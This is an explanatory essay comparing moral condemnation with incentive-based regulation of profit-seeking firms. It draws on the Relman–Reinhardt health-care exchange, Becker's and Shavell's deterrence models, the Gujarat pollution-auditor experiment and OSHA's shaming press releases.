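# Moral condemnation and incentive-based design in the regulation of profit-seeking industries

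## What do the two approaches claim?

Profit-seeking companies sometimes cause harm. A nursing home may cut its staff too far, a bank may sell loans its customers cannot repay, or a drug company may play down a side effect. People who want to stop this can condemn the company as a wrongdoer or change the rules so that the harmful conduct is no longer profitable. Lawyers, economists and physicians have argued for decades over which works better, and the debate now extends to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

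In *An Exchange on For-Profit Health Care* (1986), Arnold Relman, a physician and the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Uwe Reinhardt, an economist at Princeton, argued by letter. Both sat on a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health. The committee had to assess investor-owned hospital chains, which were fairly new and growing fast. *Profit and Health Care*, the opening chapter of the committee's report, cites Relman's 1980 estimate that for-profit businesses received 20 to 25 percent of American spending on personal health care. The two men wrote the letters between August and December 1984, and the Institute printed them with the report two years later.

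### The doctor and the economist

Relman argued that ill and frightened patients depend almost wholly on their doctor's advice, which may determine how long and how well they live. The relationship works only if patients can trust doctors to put them first, so society holds doctors to legal and ethical duties well beyond the honest dealing it expects of a shopkeeper. Relman wrote that doctors were not naturally better people than businessmen, but he thought that their duties mattered and that commerce was weakening them. In his view, too many of his colleagues were succumbing to "the lure of easy profits".

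Extended further than Relman took it, this becomes a strong argument for moral condemnation. If no contract spells out a duty and no inspector can check it, the duty survives only while people treat a breach of it as shameful. A payment formula can reward the parts of a doctor's work that an outsider can measure, but the rest still depends on conscience. If the public stops condemning bad doctors and only adjusts their fees, it gives up its only control over what they do in the consulting room.

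Reinhardt answered that the medical profession had never behaved the way its rhetoric suggested. He said doctors insisted on a separate fee for every service, implying that they could not do their best work otherwise. They settled in pleasant places where there was money and left the inner cities short of doctors. The American Medical Association's own code of ethics let them choose whom to serve, and many turned away patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor, because it paid too little. He also presented a graph showing that poor Americans began to see doctors much more often from the mid-1960s. He thought new federal payments were a likelier explanation than a sudden rise in doctors' generosity or in illness among the poor. He concluded that the hospital chains would likewise treat uninsured patients if they were paid to do so.

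He thought doctors were about as decent as car mechanics and company directors, which to him meant fairly decent, and "just as frail under severe economic pressure". When a country has more hospital capacity than it is willing to pay for, he argued, non-profit hospitals will scramble for money too, so denouncing the investors misses the cause. He proposed searching instead for incentives that would let providers "do good by doing well". He thought this could probably be done but said he could not guarantee it.

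Each man sometimes used the other's approach. Relman wanted a rule that doctors should hold no shares in health-care businesses and enter no joint ventures with hospitals. This is incentive design, because it removes the temptation instead of scolding those who give in to it. In a later article on the website of PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, he attributed rising medical costs most of all to the incentives in how America pays for and organizes care. Reinhardt condemned voters rather than hospitals, calling the unwillingness of well-off Americans to pay for the care of the poor "a moral crisis". Their remaining disagreement is narrower than the tone of the letters suggests. It is about how much of the remedy for a firm's harm can come from blame, and how much has to come from changing what is profitable.

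### What the terms cover

Moral condemnation means publicly judging a firm or its managers to be wrongdoers. Regulators, courts, campaign groups, newspapers and the firm's own staff can all do this. Incentive-based design means writing rules that change which actions are profitable, so that a firm seeking only its own gain behaves acceptably.

Howse's 1993 law review article *Retrenchment, Reform or Revolution?* describes a narrower version of incentive-based design. The state sets a goal or charges a price for harm, lets firms decide how to respond, and tries to alter their preferences as little as possible. The usual contrast is with "command-and-control" regulation, in which officials prescribe conduct in detail and enforce it with fines and injunctions. The wider definition of incentive-based design also includes some of those commands, since a large enough fine for breaking a detailed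 rule changes which conduct is profitable.

Condemnation is easily confused with disclosure, punishment and prohibition, which often accompany it. A health department that publishes every hospital's infection rate without comment gives patients useful information without accusing anyone. It becomes condemnation when someone adds a judgment that a hospital has done wrong. Regulators sometimes want to convey that judgment. In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, a 2014 book manuscript, the economist Samuel Bowles notes that market regulation combines fines with orders to disclose the wrong to shareholders or the public, so as to shame the culprit.

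Punishment imposes a burden, with or without blame. Thomas (2019), in *Making Sense of Corporate Criminals*, describes economic theories on which criminal law, at least for corporations, has no special moral character. On that view, a criminal fine and a civil fine of the same size should have much the same effect. Buell, in *The Blaming Function of Entity Criminal Liability*, argues that the doctrine that a company can itself commit a crime began with a thin rationale like that of compensation law, but that prosecutions now sometimes serve as a way for society to blame an institution. Others, such as newspapers, can also blame a company without punishing it.

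Howse discusses the view of Steven Kelman, a critic of economists' environmental proposals, that a ban is consistent with marking conduct as wrong, whereas a charge makes the conduct legitimate for anyone who pays. Howse doubts that the difference is so simple. Governments have often banned things and then barely enforced the ban, and he questions whether that carries more stigma than a substantial tax that officials actually collect. Relman's rule against doctors' shareholdings also shows that a ban need not condemn anyone, because it would have bound honest and greedy doctors alike without accusing either group of wrongdoing.

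Evidence that a bank behaved better after a prosecution does not establish whether the cause was the fine, the publicity, the court-appointed monitor, or the shame.

### Smoke and gearboxes

Relman and Reinhardt both accepted that self-interest sometimes goes wrong. Two problems account for much of it.

Third-party harm, which economists call a negative externality, is harm to people who are not the firm's customers, workers or investors. Bowles's example is second-hand smoke. The smoker and the tobacco company have agreed to a deal, but the person at the next table breathes the smoke without having agreed to anything or being paid. Neither the smoker nor the company has a financial reason to care about this harm. A designer would put a price on the smoke, perhaps through a tax, so that the people who cause the harm pay for it. Someone who relied on condemnation would try to make smoking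 beside other people shameful.

Information is asymmetric when a firm knows its risks, costs or conduct better than the regulator does. Customers face a similar problem when a mechanic says their car needs a new gearbox and they pay because they have no way to check. Reinhardt used car repair to argue that doctors are nothing special, since he had to trust mechanics too and had mostly found them honest. Relman replied that nobody who had ever been really sick would take the comparison seriously. Reinhardt seems right that patients and car owners face the same kind of problem, though Relman also seems right that patients have more at stake.

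A regulator looking at a hospital or a bank is in much the same position as the car owner. This hampers both approaches, because officials can attach financial incentives only to conduct they can measure, and journalists have to discover misconduct before they can denounce it.

### Knaves, knights and muddlers

Much of the disagreement over remedies comes from disagreement about what firms are like. The philosopher David Hume supplied the maxim for incentive-based design in his *Essays* of 1742. He wrote that anyone designing a system of government should suppose every man "to be a knave", with no end but private interest, and should arrange things so that his greed serves the public. Hume meant this as a precaution, not a description of people. Bowles quotes the next sentence, in which Hume finds it strange that a maxim should be true in politics and "false in fact". The reasoning is that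 a rule that works on knaves will also restrain honest people, while a rule that relies on honesty will fail against knaves. Bowles disputes the first claim because rules made for knaves can weaken everyone else's better motives, an effect economists call crowding out.

Julian Le Grand, a British scholar of social policy, contrasted the self-interested knave with the knight, who acts for the good of others. A regulator who expects knights will appeal to duty and treat a public rebuke as a serious sanction, because knights mind being thought dishonourable. If the regulator expects knaves, it will focus on changing the payoffs.

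Under the prevailing theory of Canadian and American corporate law, as Howse explains, firms should maximize their shareholders' wealth within the limits of their contracts, and a firm as an institution has no conscience to appeal to. But it may still consider what a boycott would cost, and its managers and staff do have consciences. Condemnation can therefore influence a firm through its revenue or through its people, and only the second route depends on people who act from moral motives.

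Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three types of rule-breaking firm instead of two, after interviewing American inspectors and the firms they inspected in the late 1970s. The amoral calculator breaks a rule when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The political citizen breaks it because its managers think it is unreasonable. The incompetent organization breaks it by mistake, because nobody read the rule or the person who did had no authority over the factory floor.

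Each type of violator needs a different remedy. The calculator calls for deterrence through more inspections and heavier fines. These may make the political citizen worse, since a heavy fine for breaking a rule its managers consider foolish confirms their opinion of the regulator. An inspector does better to negotiate with such a firm, and sometimes to give way. The incompetent firm needs instruction. Kagan and Scholz warned that an agency that assumes all violators are of one type does damage whenever it meets another.

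Condemnation does not suit any of the three types of firm well. It affects the calculator only through lost business. The political citizen may accept the criticism or simply resent it. Calling an incompetent firm wicked is a mistake, though it might get management's attention.

Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, reviewed two decades of research that had begun by modeling the firm as a calculator. He observed that the model appealed to people well beyond economics because it matched the plot of a western, in which greedy villains behave only once the sheriff arrives. Anti-market campaigners applied it enthusiastically to corporations, so the people readiest to condemn firms shared the economists' picture of them.

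Workplaces became safer after the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspected and penalized them, but the size of the penalty made little difference. Scholz's explanation was that inspections alerted busy managers to dangers they would have wanted to fix anyway. This is evidence against the view that firms act purely on calculation, though only for the small fines that such agencies normally impose. He still thought very large penalties were essential for firms that refuse to cooperate.

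Firms also differ a good deal. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) summarizes a review of 33 long-run studies from the United States, Australia and Europe. In most of them, offending was common among firms, and a small number of firms seemed to account for a disproportionate share of detected violations. That share may partly reflect where inspectors looked, since they find more violations where they look more. Even so, a regulator who assumed that every firm was the same would probably waste effort on some and be too lenient with others.

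### One fine, two meanings

Howse's main objection is that asking whether the state should stigmatize harm or harness self-interest oversimplifies what moves people. A ten-million-dollar fine on a drug company that hid a side effect, for example, could be both a price and a reproach. The finance director would treat it as a price and ask whether the drug made money anyway, while a chemist at the company would see it as a verdict on her employer and start looking for another job. Replacing her would cost money, which the finance director would also notice.

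Rules can also protect good motives. Howse points out that in a street full of litter, even someone who cares about the environment may reason that her own wrapper makes no difference, while in a clean street, someone who rarely thinks about the environment may feel ashamed to drop one. A government that cleans up and penalizes the worst offenders makes it easier for everyone else to behave decently. Jeremy Bentham, one of the most calculating reformers in the design tradition, wanted to make it each man's interest to do his duty, but Bowles notes that he also believed punishments should be "moral lessons".

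The objection is sound, but a regulator still has most of her decisions to make. She must set the size of the fine and decide whether to insist on an admission of guilt. With a limited budget, she must also choose whether to spend next year naming offenders or rewriting a payment formula.

### What counts as better

The first test is whether harm falls, for example whether fewer patients die or fewer borrowers lose their homes. A rise in prosecutions, apologies or compliance does not count by itself. Scholz ranks compliance below a rule's purpose because full obedience to a clumsy rule can be very wasteful. He would also have regulators ask whether anyone can reverse the harm or compensate for it, since a court can return stolen money but cannot undo a death.

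Cost includes what the regulator spends, what firms spend, and the useful things that firms stop doing. Gaming means improving the measured result without improving what the measure stands for. For example, a hospital that turns away the sickest patients will report fewer deaths. Firms can also game condemnation by improving their publicity instead of their conduct. An improvement is durable if it outlasts the inspector's visit, the news story or the government that wrote the rule.

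Fairness is the test that designers are most inclined to dismiss. In *The Search for Accountability in Corporate Criminal Law*, Granik (2026) treats accountability as the foundation of punishment and a source of some justice for victims. Granik argues that it remains out of reach in corporate cases because street crime and corporate crime have separate systems of criminal law. A well-designed rule could eliminate future harm and still leave the people who profited from past harm rich and unnamed. Condemnation can also be unfair when it targets the wrong firm or treats a confused manager as a villain.

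Last, evaluating an approach requires separating its effect from everything else that happened at the time, and the evidence is often insufficient for this. Reinhardt's graph, for example, shows that care for the poor rose when federal money arrived, and his interpretation is probably right. But Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, a year before it created Medicaid, so the graph alone cannot show how much each law contributed to the rise.

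## How do rules built on self-interest work?

Reinhardt wanted incentives that would let people do good by doing well, but his letters left most of the details open. Those details are the subject of mechanism design, the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to rules under which self-interested parties will produce it. Regulators can fine a firm, make it pay for the harm it causes, offer it a choice of rules, or reward it for measured results. All four methods rely on the firm to calculate which action is in its financial interest, and each fails under fairly specific conditions.

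### Fines and the odds of detection

Suppose a company can make 10 million dollars by breaking a rule, and the regulator detects one such breach in ten. If the fine is 50 million, the company expects to pay 5 million on average, so breaking the rule still leaves it 5 million ahead. The fine has to exceed 100 million before the breach stops being profitable. In general, deterrence requires

p × f > G

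where p is the chance of detection, f is the fine and G is the gain. The fine here includes any part of the gain that the court takes back. If the court confiscates the 10 million separately, a further fine of just over 90 million is enough.

The reasoning comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. It covers offences of every kind, including tax evasion and white-collar crime. Becker thought economists had neglected the subject because they considered it too immoral for scientific attention. He argues that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money, and that criminals share other people's basic motives but have different costs and benefits.

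Becker did not aim to stop all crime, because catching and punishing offenders is expensive. He looked for the policy that minimizes the total loss to society:

L = D + C + b × p × f × O

D is the net damage from offences, the harm they do minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of police and courts. The last term is the cost of punishment, where O is the number of offences and b measures how much society loses for each dollar's worth of punishment an offender suffers. For a fine, b is about zero, because somebody else receives the money. For prison it is above one, because the public also pays for guards and buildings. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, points out that this implies an optimal amount of crime. Any regulator with a limited budget has to accept something like this, though many people find it repellent.

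Since fines cost little to impose and detection is expensive, the formula gives governments a reason to cut inspectors and raise fines. A one-in-ten chance of paying 100 million costs a firm the same on average as a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 10 billion. Becker recognized that judges and juries might refuse to convict if fines were too high, so raising a fine could lower the chance that anyone pays it. He also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, and early studies of American crime data found the same. In his model, this means that offenders prefer risk, which seems implausible for the average compliance department.

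A more ordinary reason companies may disregard rare, heavy fines is that their managers' interests can differ from the firm's. Howse warns that predicting the effect of an incentive requires understanding such conflicts. A division head whose bonus depends on this year's profit may not care much about a fine that shareholders will pay long after she has left. A fine that the formula sets correctly for the company can therefore fail to deter the person who makes the decision.

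The regulator also has to know p, which is hard to estimate because she sees only the offences she detects. If she believes she catches one in ten but actually catches one in fifty, her fine of 100 million is a fifth of what she needs.

### Firms that cannot pay

A fine of 10 billion dollars deters a company worth 2 billion no more than a fine of 2 billion does. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize scholars for treating injurers who escape detection and injurers who have no money as the same problem. The distinction matters for remedies because a larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection but not for an injurer's inability to pay.

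The second problem is most serious for liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Strict liability seems well suited to third-party harm because the regulator does not need to know which precautions are worthwhile. A firm that expects to pay for every accident has reason to find out for itself.

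Liability works only if the firm can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when it cannot. Someone with assets of 30,000 dollars will treat a judgment for 100,000 the same as one for 30,000, because he loses everything either way. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, and companies can be too.

A hypothetical firm has 10 billion dollars in assets and a plant with a 0.1 percent chance of causing 100 billion in harm. The expected harm is 100 million. A precaution costing 50 million would remove the risk, so society would gain if the firm bought it. But the firm cannot lose more than 10 billion, so its own expected loss is only 10 million, and it declines the precaution. Buying it would be in the firm's interest only if its assets exceeded 50 billion.

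Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, H the harm and A the firm's assets. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)H, but a firm that is indifferent to risk minimizes x + p(x)A. In the example, A is a tenth of H, so the firm takes into account only ten cents of every dollar of harm. In Shavell's model, injurers whose assets are low enough take no care under strict liability.

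The same cap also distorts the decision whether to build the plant at all. Suppose the plant would earn 60 million before any payment for accidents, and nobody could make it safer. The expected harm is 100 million, so society would be better off without the plant. The firm would still build it, because it expects to lose only 10 million.

Negligence rules sometimes induce more care than strict liability. Suppose the only available precaution costs 8 million and halves the chance of disaster. It is worth taking for society, because it removes 50 million of expected harm. Under strict liability the firm refuses, because its own expected loss falls only from 10 million to 5 million. Under a negligence rule, if a court would treat the precaution as sufficient care, the firm takes it, because spending 8 million removes its entire expected liability of 10 million. But a careful firm then pays nothing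 for the accidents that still happen, so it may run a plant that should not exist. Courts also have to determine what sufficient care is, which strict liability was meant to make unnecessary.

Shavell considered the possible remedies and found problems with all of them. Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay a premium that reflects the whole expected harm, so the firm stops undertaking activities that are not worth their risk. Firms often will not buy this cover voluntarily, because part of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne themselves. For a man with 30,000 dollars who buys 100,000 dollars of cover, that part is seven-tenths of the premium.

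Insurance can also make firms less careful. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers and charge less if it does, but it has much more trouble checking whether the staff are well trained. Shavell imagined an electricity company worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. If training makes no difference to the premium, the company may cut training. Without insurance, it would at least have its own $200 million at stake. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would weaken deterrence.

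A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, notes that this may shut out firms that ought to operate. In an earlier paper, he gave the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but whose expected harm is only about 100,000 dollars. A firm willing to pay that 100,000 dollars should be allowed to run the plant, but a rule requiring 2 million dollars in assets would exclude it.

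Courts can also extend liability to a parent company or to shareholders, which helps if those parties have money and can control the firm. Regulators can order precautions directly, but they need the technical knowledge that liability was meant to make unnecessary. Prison can deter managers who have no money to lose, at some cost to the public. Shavell suspected that a combination would work best, though he did not work out which combination.

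### Menus that sort firms

Fines and liability both leave the regulator guessing which firms are dangerous. A dangerous firm has an incentive to claim that it is safe, so she can't rely on asking. Economists suggest offering firms a choice of rules, designed so that safe and dangerous firms prefer different ones, a method they call screening. Car insurers do this when they offer a cheaper policy to drivers who agree to pay the first thousand dollars of any claim. Drivers who expect to crash tend to refuse, which reveals a risk they would not have admitted on a form.

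Suppose there are two kinds of firm. A safe firm expects to cause 2 million dollars in harm, and a risky one expects to cause 20 million. The regulator cannot tell them apart, but each firm knows which kind it is. She offers two options:

- The firm declares that it has no serious hazard and opens itself to an audit. The audit costs it 1 million. A firm that is hiding a hazard also faces an expected penalty of 40 million.
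- The firm skips the audit and pays for all the harm it causes.

| | Cost of the open audit | Cost of full liability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | 1 million | 2 million | Audit |
| Risky firm | 41 million | 20 million | Liability |

Each firm picks the cheaper option, and its choice reveals what kind of firm it is. The risky firm will also remove its hazard and take the audit if the removal costs less than 19 million.

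Strict liability for everyone would already make both firms pay for their harm. The menu also shows the regulator beforehand which firms refused the audit, so she can send her inspectors to them first. A court learns that a plant was dangerous only after an accident.

The scheme works only if the numbers fall within certain limits. If the audit cost 3 million, safe firms would choose liability as well, and the regulator would learn nothing from the choice. If the expected penalty for hiding a hazard were below 19 million, risky firms would choose the audit and hope to avoid detection. Auditors' mistakes can also drive safe firms away from the audit. Suppose the expected penalty of 40 million comes from an 80 percent chance of catching a hidden hazard and a penalty of 50 million. If auditors wrongly accuse safe firms more than 2 percent of the time, the audit costs a safe firm over 2 million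 on average, and it too will prefer liability.

The judgment-proof problem can also stop the menu from separating safe firms from risky ones. Suppose the harm would be 2 billion, with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring at the safe firm and a 1 percent chance at the risky one. If each firm has only 500 million in assets, liability costs them an expected 0.5 million and 5 million respectively, so both choose liability.

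The menu also requires a firm to know its own type, because it can only draw out information the firm already has. This is a reasonable assumption about the amoral calculator that Kagan and Scholz described, but not about their incompetent organization, which may sincerely declare itself safe because it has never checked for hazards.

### Paying for measurable results

A regulator can reward good results instead of penalizing harm, but most jobs include some results that she cannot measure. The leading example in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever was on the test. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher's employers caught her giving pupils the test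 answers.

The mechanism is simple. A worker divides her effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and effort on either tires her equally. Her pay is

w = αx + β

where x is the measured result, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed wage. An extra hour on the measured task earns her something, and an extra hour on the unmeasured task earns her nothing. If she responds only to pay, any bonus at all moves her whole effort to the measured task. When the unmeasured task is essential, so that the job is worthless without it, the best bonus rate is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage is then better than any bonus of this form, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

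Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why contracts for home renovation seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and infuriating. A builder offered such a bonus would hurry, and the homeowner has no good way to measure the care and attention to detail that might be lost. Commercial buyers do use these bonuses, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial work is standardized enough for the buyer to check its quality.

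A bonus does less damage if doing one task makes the other easier. If drilling arithmetic makes it easier for a teacher to teach reasoning, rewarding the arithmetic is good for both. An employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person on a strong bonus and the rest to another on a flat wage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof assumes that people take some pleasure in work and will do a certain amount of it without a bonus. This assumption matters for the dispute between Relman and Reinhardt. Without it, a flat wage would produce nothing, because workers would act like Hume's knave and take the money without doing the work. So according to one of the main results in the economics of incentives, the employer should remove the incentive and rely on the worker's willingness to do a decent job.

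The flat wage is also less useful for regulating companies than for managing employees. A salaried teacher gains nothing by neglecting her pupils' writing, but a company paid a flat fee, such as a hospital paid a fixed amount for each patient, keeps every dollar it does not spend. The company therefore has a strong incentive to cut any aspect of quality that nobody measures, and a regulator cannot remove that incentive by withholding bonuses. This gives Relman's worry about investor-owned medicine a firmer economic basis than he gave it himself.

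### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a field experiment on what happens when a regulator changes the incentives of the people who measure pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, one of India's fastest-growing industrial states. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required the plants with the greatest potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator.

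Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could expect to lose a client by reporting high pollution and to gain work by being known as lenient. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. This was less than the researchers estimated the measurements should have cost, which suggests that auditors were not taking all of them. The written rules against cheating were severe, and the regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, but plants, auditors and officials all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

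The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system for two years and left the others under the old one. In the reformed group they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the real cost.
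- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Audits under the old rules were as unreliable as their critics had said. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but engineers who checked those plants found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant in compliance.

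Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to file a false reading of this kind. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants that did not pay them. This makes it unlikely that the problem came from a few dishonest auditors, and it supports Reinhardt's view of professionals as ordinary people who give in to economic pressure.

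The plants then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audit, average emissions in the reformed group were 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The average reduction was modest, but it came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits therefore raised the chance of being caught (p in Becker's formula) for plants that already had good reason to fear the penalty (f). In a state where officials ignored the reports, the same reform might have made the records accurate without reducing pollution.

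The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, although they also give non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. False reporting fell but did not stop. In the reformed group, 39 percent of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings. Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. Auditors were also supposed to advise plants on controlling pollution, but the bonus rewarded only their measurements, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument gives some reason to worry that they may have neglected the advice.

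### Lobbying over the design

Before the experiment's results came out, industry in Gujarat had asked the High Court to strike down the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the reports. The court refused. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, testified in favor of requiring companies to change their financial auditors regularly. Congress left this requirement out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its 2002 law on corporate auditing. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of such auditors. They do not trace the reasons, so lobbying is only a plausible part of the explanation.

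Incentive-based design assumes that a company will break rules whenever that is profitable, which implies that it will also lobby to change them whenever that is profitable. Every device here depends on a few numbers that officials or legislators choose, such as the inspection budget, the maximum fine or the required insurance cover. In the menu example, suppose the risky firm persuades the legislature to cut the expected penalty for hiding a hazard from 40 million to 15 million. The audit option would then cost the firm 16 million in total, compared with 20 million under liability. It would declare itself safe and save 4 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that amount on lobbying for the cut. The menu's audits and penalties would still look rigorous to the public, but the risky firm would now choose the same option as safe firms.

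Technical rules may be especially vulnerable, because few outsiders can tell that 15 million is too low and 40 million is enough. The firm can tell, and it may be the only party that knows how large its hazard is. A designer can reduce the risk by choosing rules that need fewer numbers. Strict liability needs hardly any if the firm can pay, whereas a menu or a bonus formula needs several. But no formula can ensure that legislators will vote for the right numbers and keep them when the industry asks for a change.

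## How does public condemnation change a firm's conduct?

A newspaper can condemn a company without waiting for legislators to agree on the size of a penalty, but several things have to happen before the article changes what the company does.

### From a headline to a decision

Van Erp's review *Shaming and Compliance* divides the process by which condemnation changes a firm's conduct into steps. Someone has to detect an offence, trace it to a company and publish it. The news then has to reach an audience, and the audience has to disapprove strongly enough to withdraw its trust or business. Each step can fail. For example, newspapers often ignore announcements of small penalties, and they sometimes portray white-collar crime as cunning or victimless.

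Customers can stop buying from a condemned firm, and business customers may do so because they fear for their own reputations. When FIFA, football's world governing body, was accused of corruption, Visa, Adidas and Coca-Cola threatened to withdraw their sponsorship after coming under pressure themselves. Sometimes the threat of losing customers is enough to change a firm's conduct. One study in van Erp's review found that American factories cut their toxic emissions by 29 percent more if newspapers had covered those emissions, although consumers did not appear to act on the information.

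Workers can quit, ask for higher pay or demand safer conditions. Investors sell their shares if they expect any of this to reduce profits. Lawmakers may respond to a scandal with stricter rules for the whole industry, so a company's competitors also have reason to worry about its behaviour.

Public disapproval can also affect managers' consciences, by making them feel that they have let down people whose respect they want. The press may matter less here than the people a manager meets every day. In a study of Australian nursing homes, Makkai and Braithwaite found that bad publicity mattered only to the extent that it affected the opinion of colleagues, family, neighbours and friends.

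### Shame with and without a way back

How managers react to condemnation probably depends on how people condemn them. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite developed this idea in his 1989 book *Crime, Shame and Reintegration*. Van Erp explains that reintegrative shaming condemns the act but treats the offender as a good person who did something bad, and lets him return to good standing once he has corrected the wrong. Stigmatizing shaming brands the offender as a bad person and pushes him out of the community.

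Suppose an inspector discovers that a food company has hidden a report of contamination. She could tell reporters that nobody should trust the company with food again. Or she could say that hiding the report was a serious wrong, that its staff know how to run a clean plant, and that she will tell the public once they have fixed the problem. She condemns the company either way, but only the second statement gives its managers a reason to cooperate.

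Braithwaite predicts that reintegrative shaming will reduce offending and that stigmatizing shaming may increase it. People follow shared rules partly because they want the respect of others who follow them, so an offender who can regain that respect has a reason to reform. If everyone treats the offence as his defining trait, reforming won't win back their respect, and he may prefer the company of people who see nothing wrong in what he did. Condemnation can also make reform harder for a company financially, because a firm that has lost its customers and investors may be unable to afford safer equipment, training and extra staff.

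The evidence for this prediction is suggestive. Among Australians whom the tax authority had charged with breaking tax rules, those who felt stigmatized were more likely to report evading tax than those who felt officials had treated them with respect. The survey cannot establish that stigma caused the evasion, since people who intend to keep cheating may also resent officials more. It also covered individual taxpayers, whereas a company's response depends on many people, some of whom may have had nothing to do with the offence.

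Braithwaite's prediction is mainly about the offender. A regulator who names one company usually hopes to influence many others, and harsh treatment might frighten them even if it makes the offender behave worse.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence on how companies respond to public condemnation of other companies comes from Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), which examines press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator. A 2017 draft describes the method in detail. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than one percent of workplaces a year, and the average inspection led to only about $4,600 in penalties. Becker's model of crime would predict very little deterrence from that.

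In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in three of the ten regions). About one inspection in a hundred reached that level. OSHA sent local newspapers and trade publications these releases, which listed the violations and implied that the employer was endangering its workers. David Michaels, who became head of the agency soon afterwards, called this "regulation by shaming".

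Comparing publicized workplaces with all others would be misleading, because OSHA publicized the worst ones. Comparing factories just above and just below the penalty cutoff avoids this problem. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first qualifies for a press release. Which side of the cutoff a factory falls on depends partly on luck, such as how strict its inspector is. OSHA did not publish the cutoff, so managers had no reason to negotiate penalties below it, and officials told Johnson that inspectors calculated penalties mechanically. He found no unusual bunching of penalties on either side of the cutoff and no sudden difference there in the factories' earlier records. The comparison therefore approximates an experiment in which OSHA chose at random which offenders to publicize.

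Johnson then examined later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. If the first factory's penalty had just passed the cutoff, inspectors found an average of 0.45 fewer violations at each of these neighbours. This understates the effect of a press release, because regional offices followed the rule inconsistently and passing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per neighbour when OSHA issued a release. Neighbours of factories just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so this is a fall of 73 percent.

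Workers also seem to have become safer. Over the next three years, the neighbours of factories just above the cutoff had about half as many inspections prompted by a death or by an accident that hospitalised three or more workers as the neighbours of factories just below it. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is less certain than the one for violations. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, and when Johnson repeated the analysis with made-up cutoffs, the effect disappeared.

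The published paper equates one press release with 210 inspections. Johnson explained the calculation to a trade magazine, in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and it found about 30 percent fewer violations there. Earlier research had estimated that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. So one release does the work of roughly

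311 × 30 / 48 ≈ 194

inspections, and rounding in these figures may explain the gap between 194 and 210.

The number of inspections equivalent to one press release depends heavily on how large an area one counts. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres and arrived at a minimum of 40. The calculation also leaves out any deterrent effect an inspection has on neighbouring workplaces, though news of inspections may spread without a press release. Press releases could not have replaced inspections, because OSHA had to inspect a factory and penalize it heavily before publicizing its violations.

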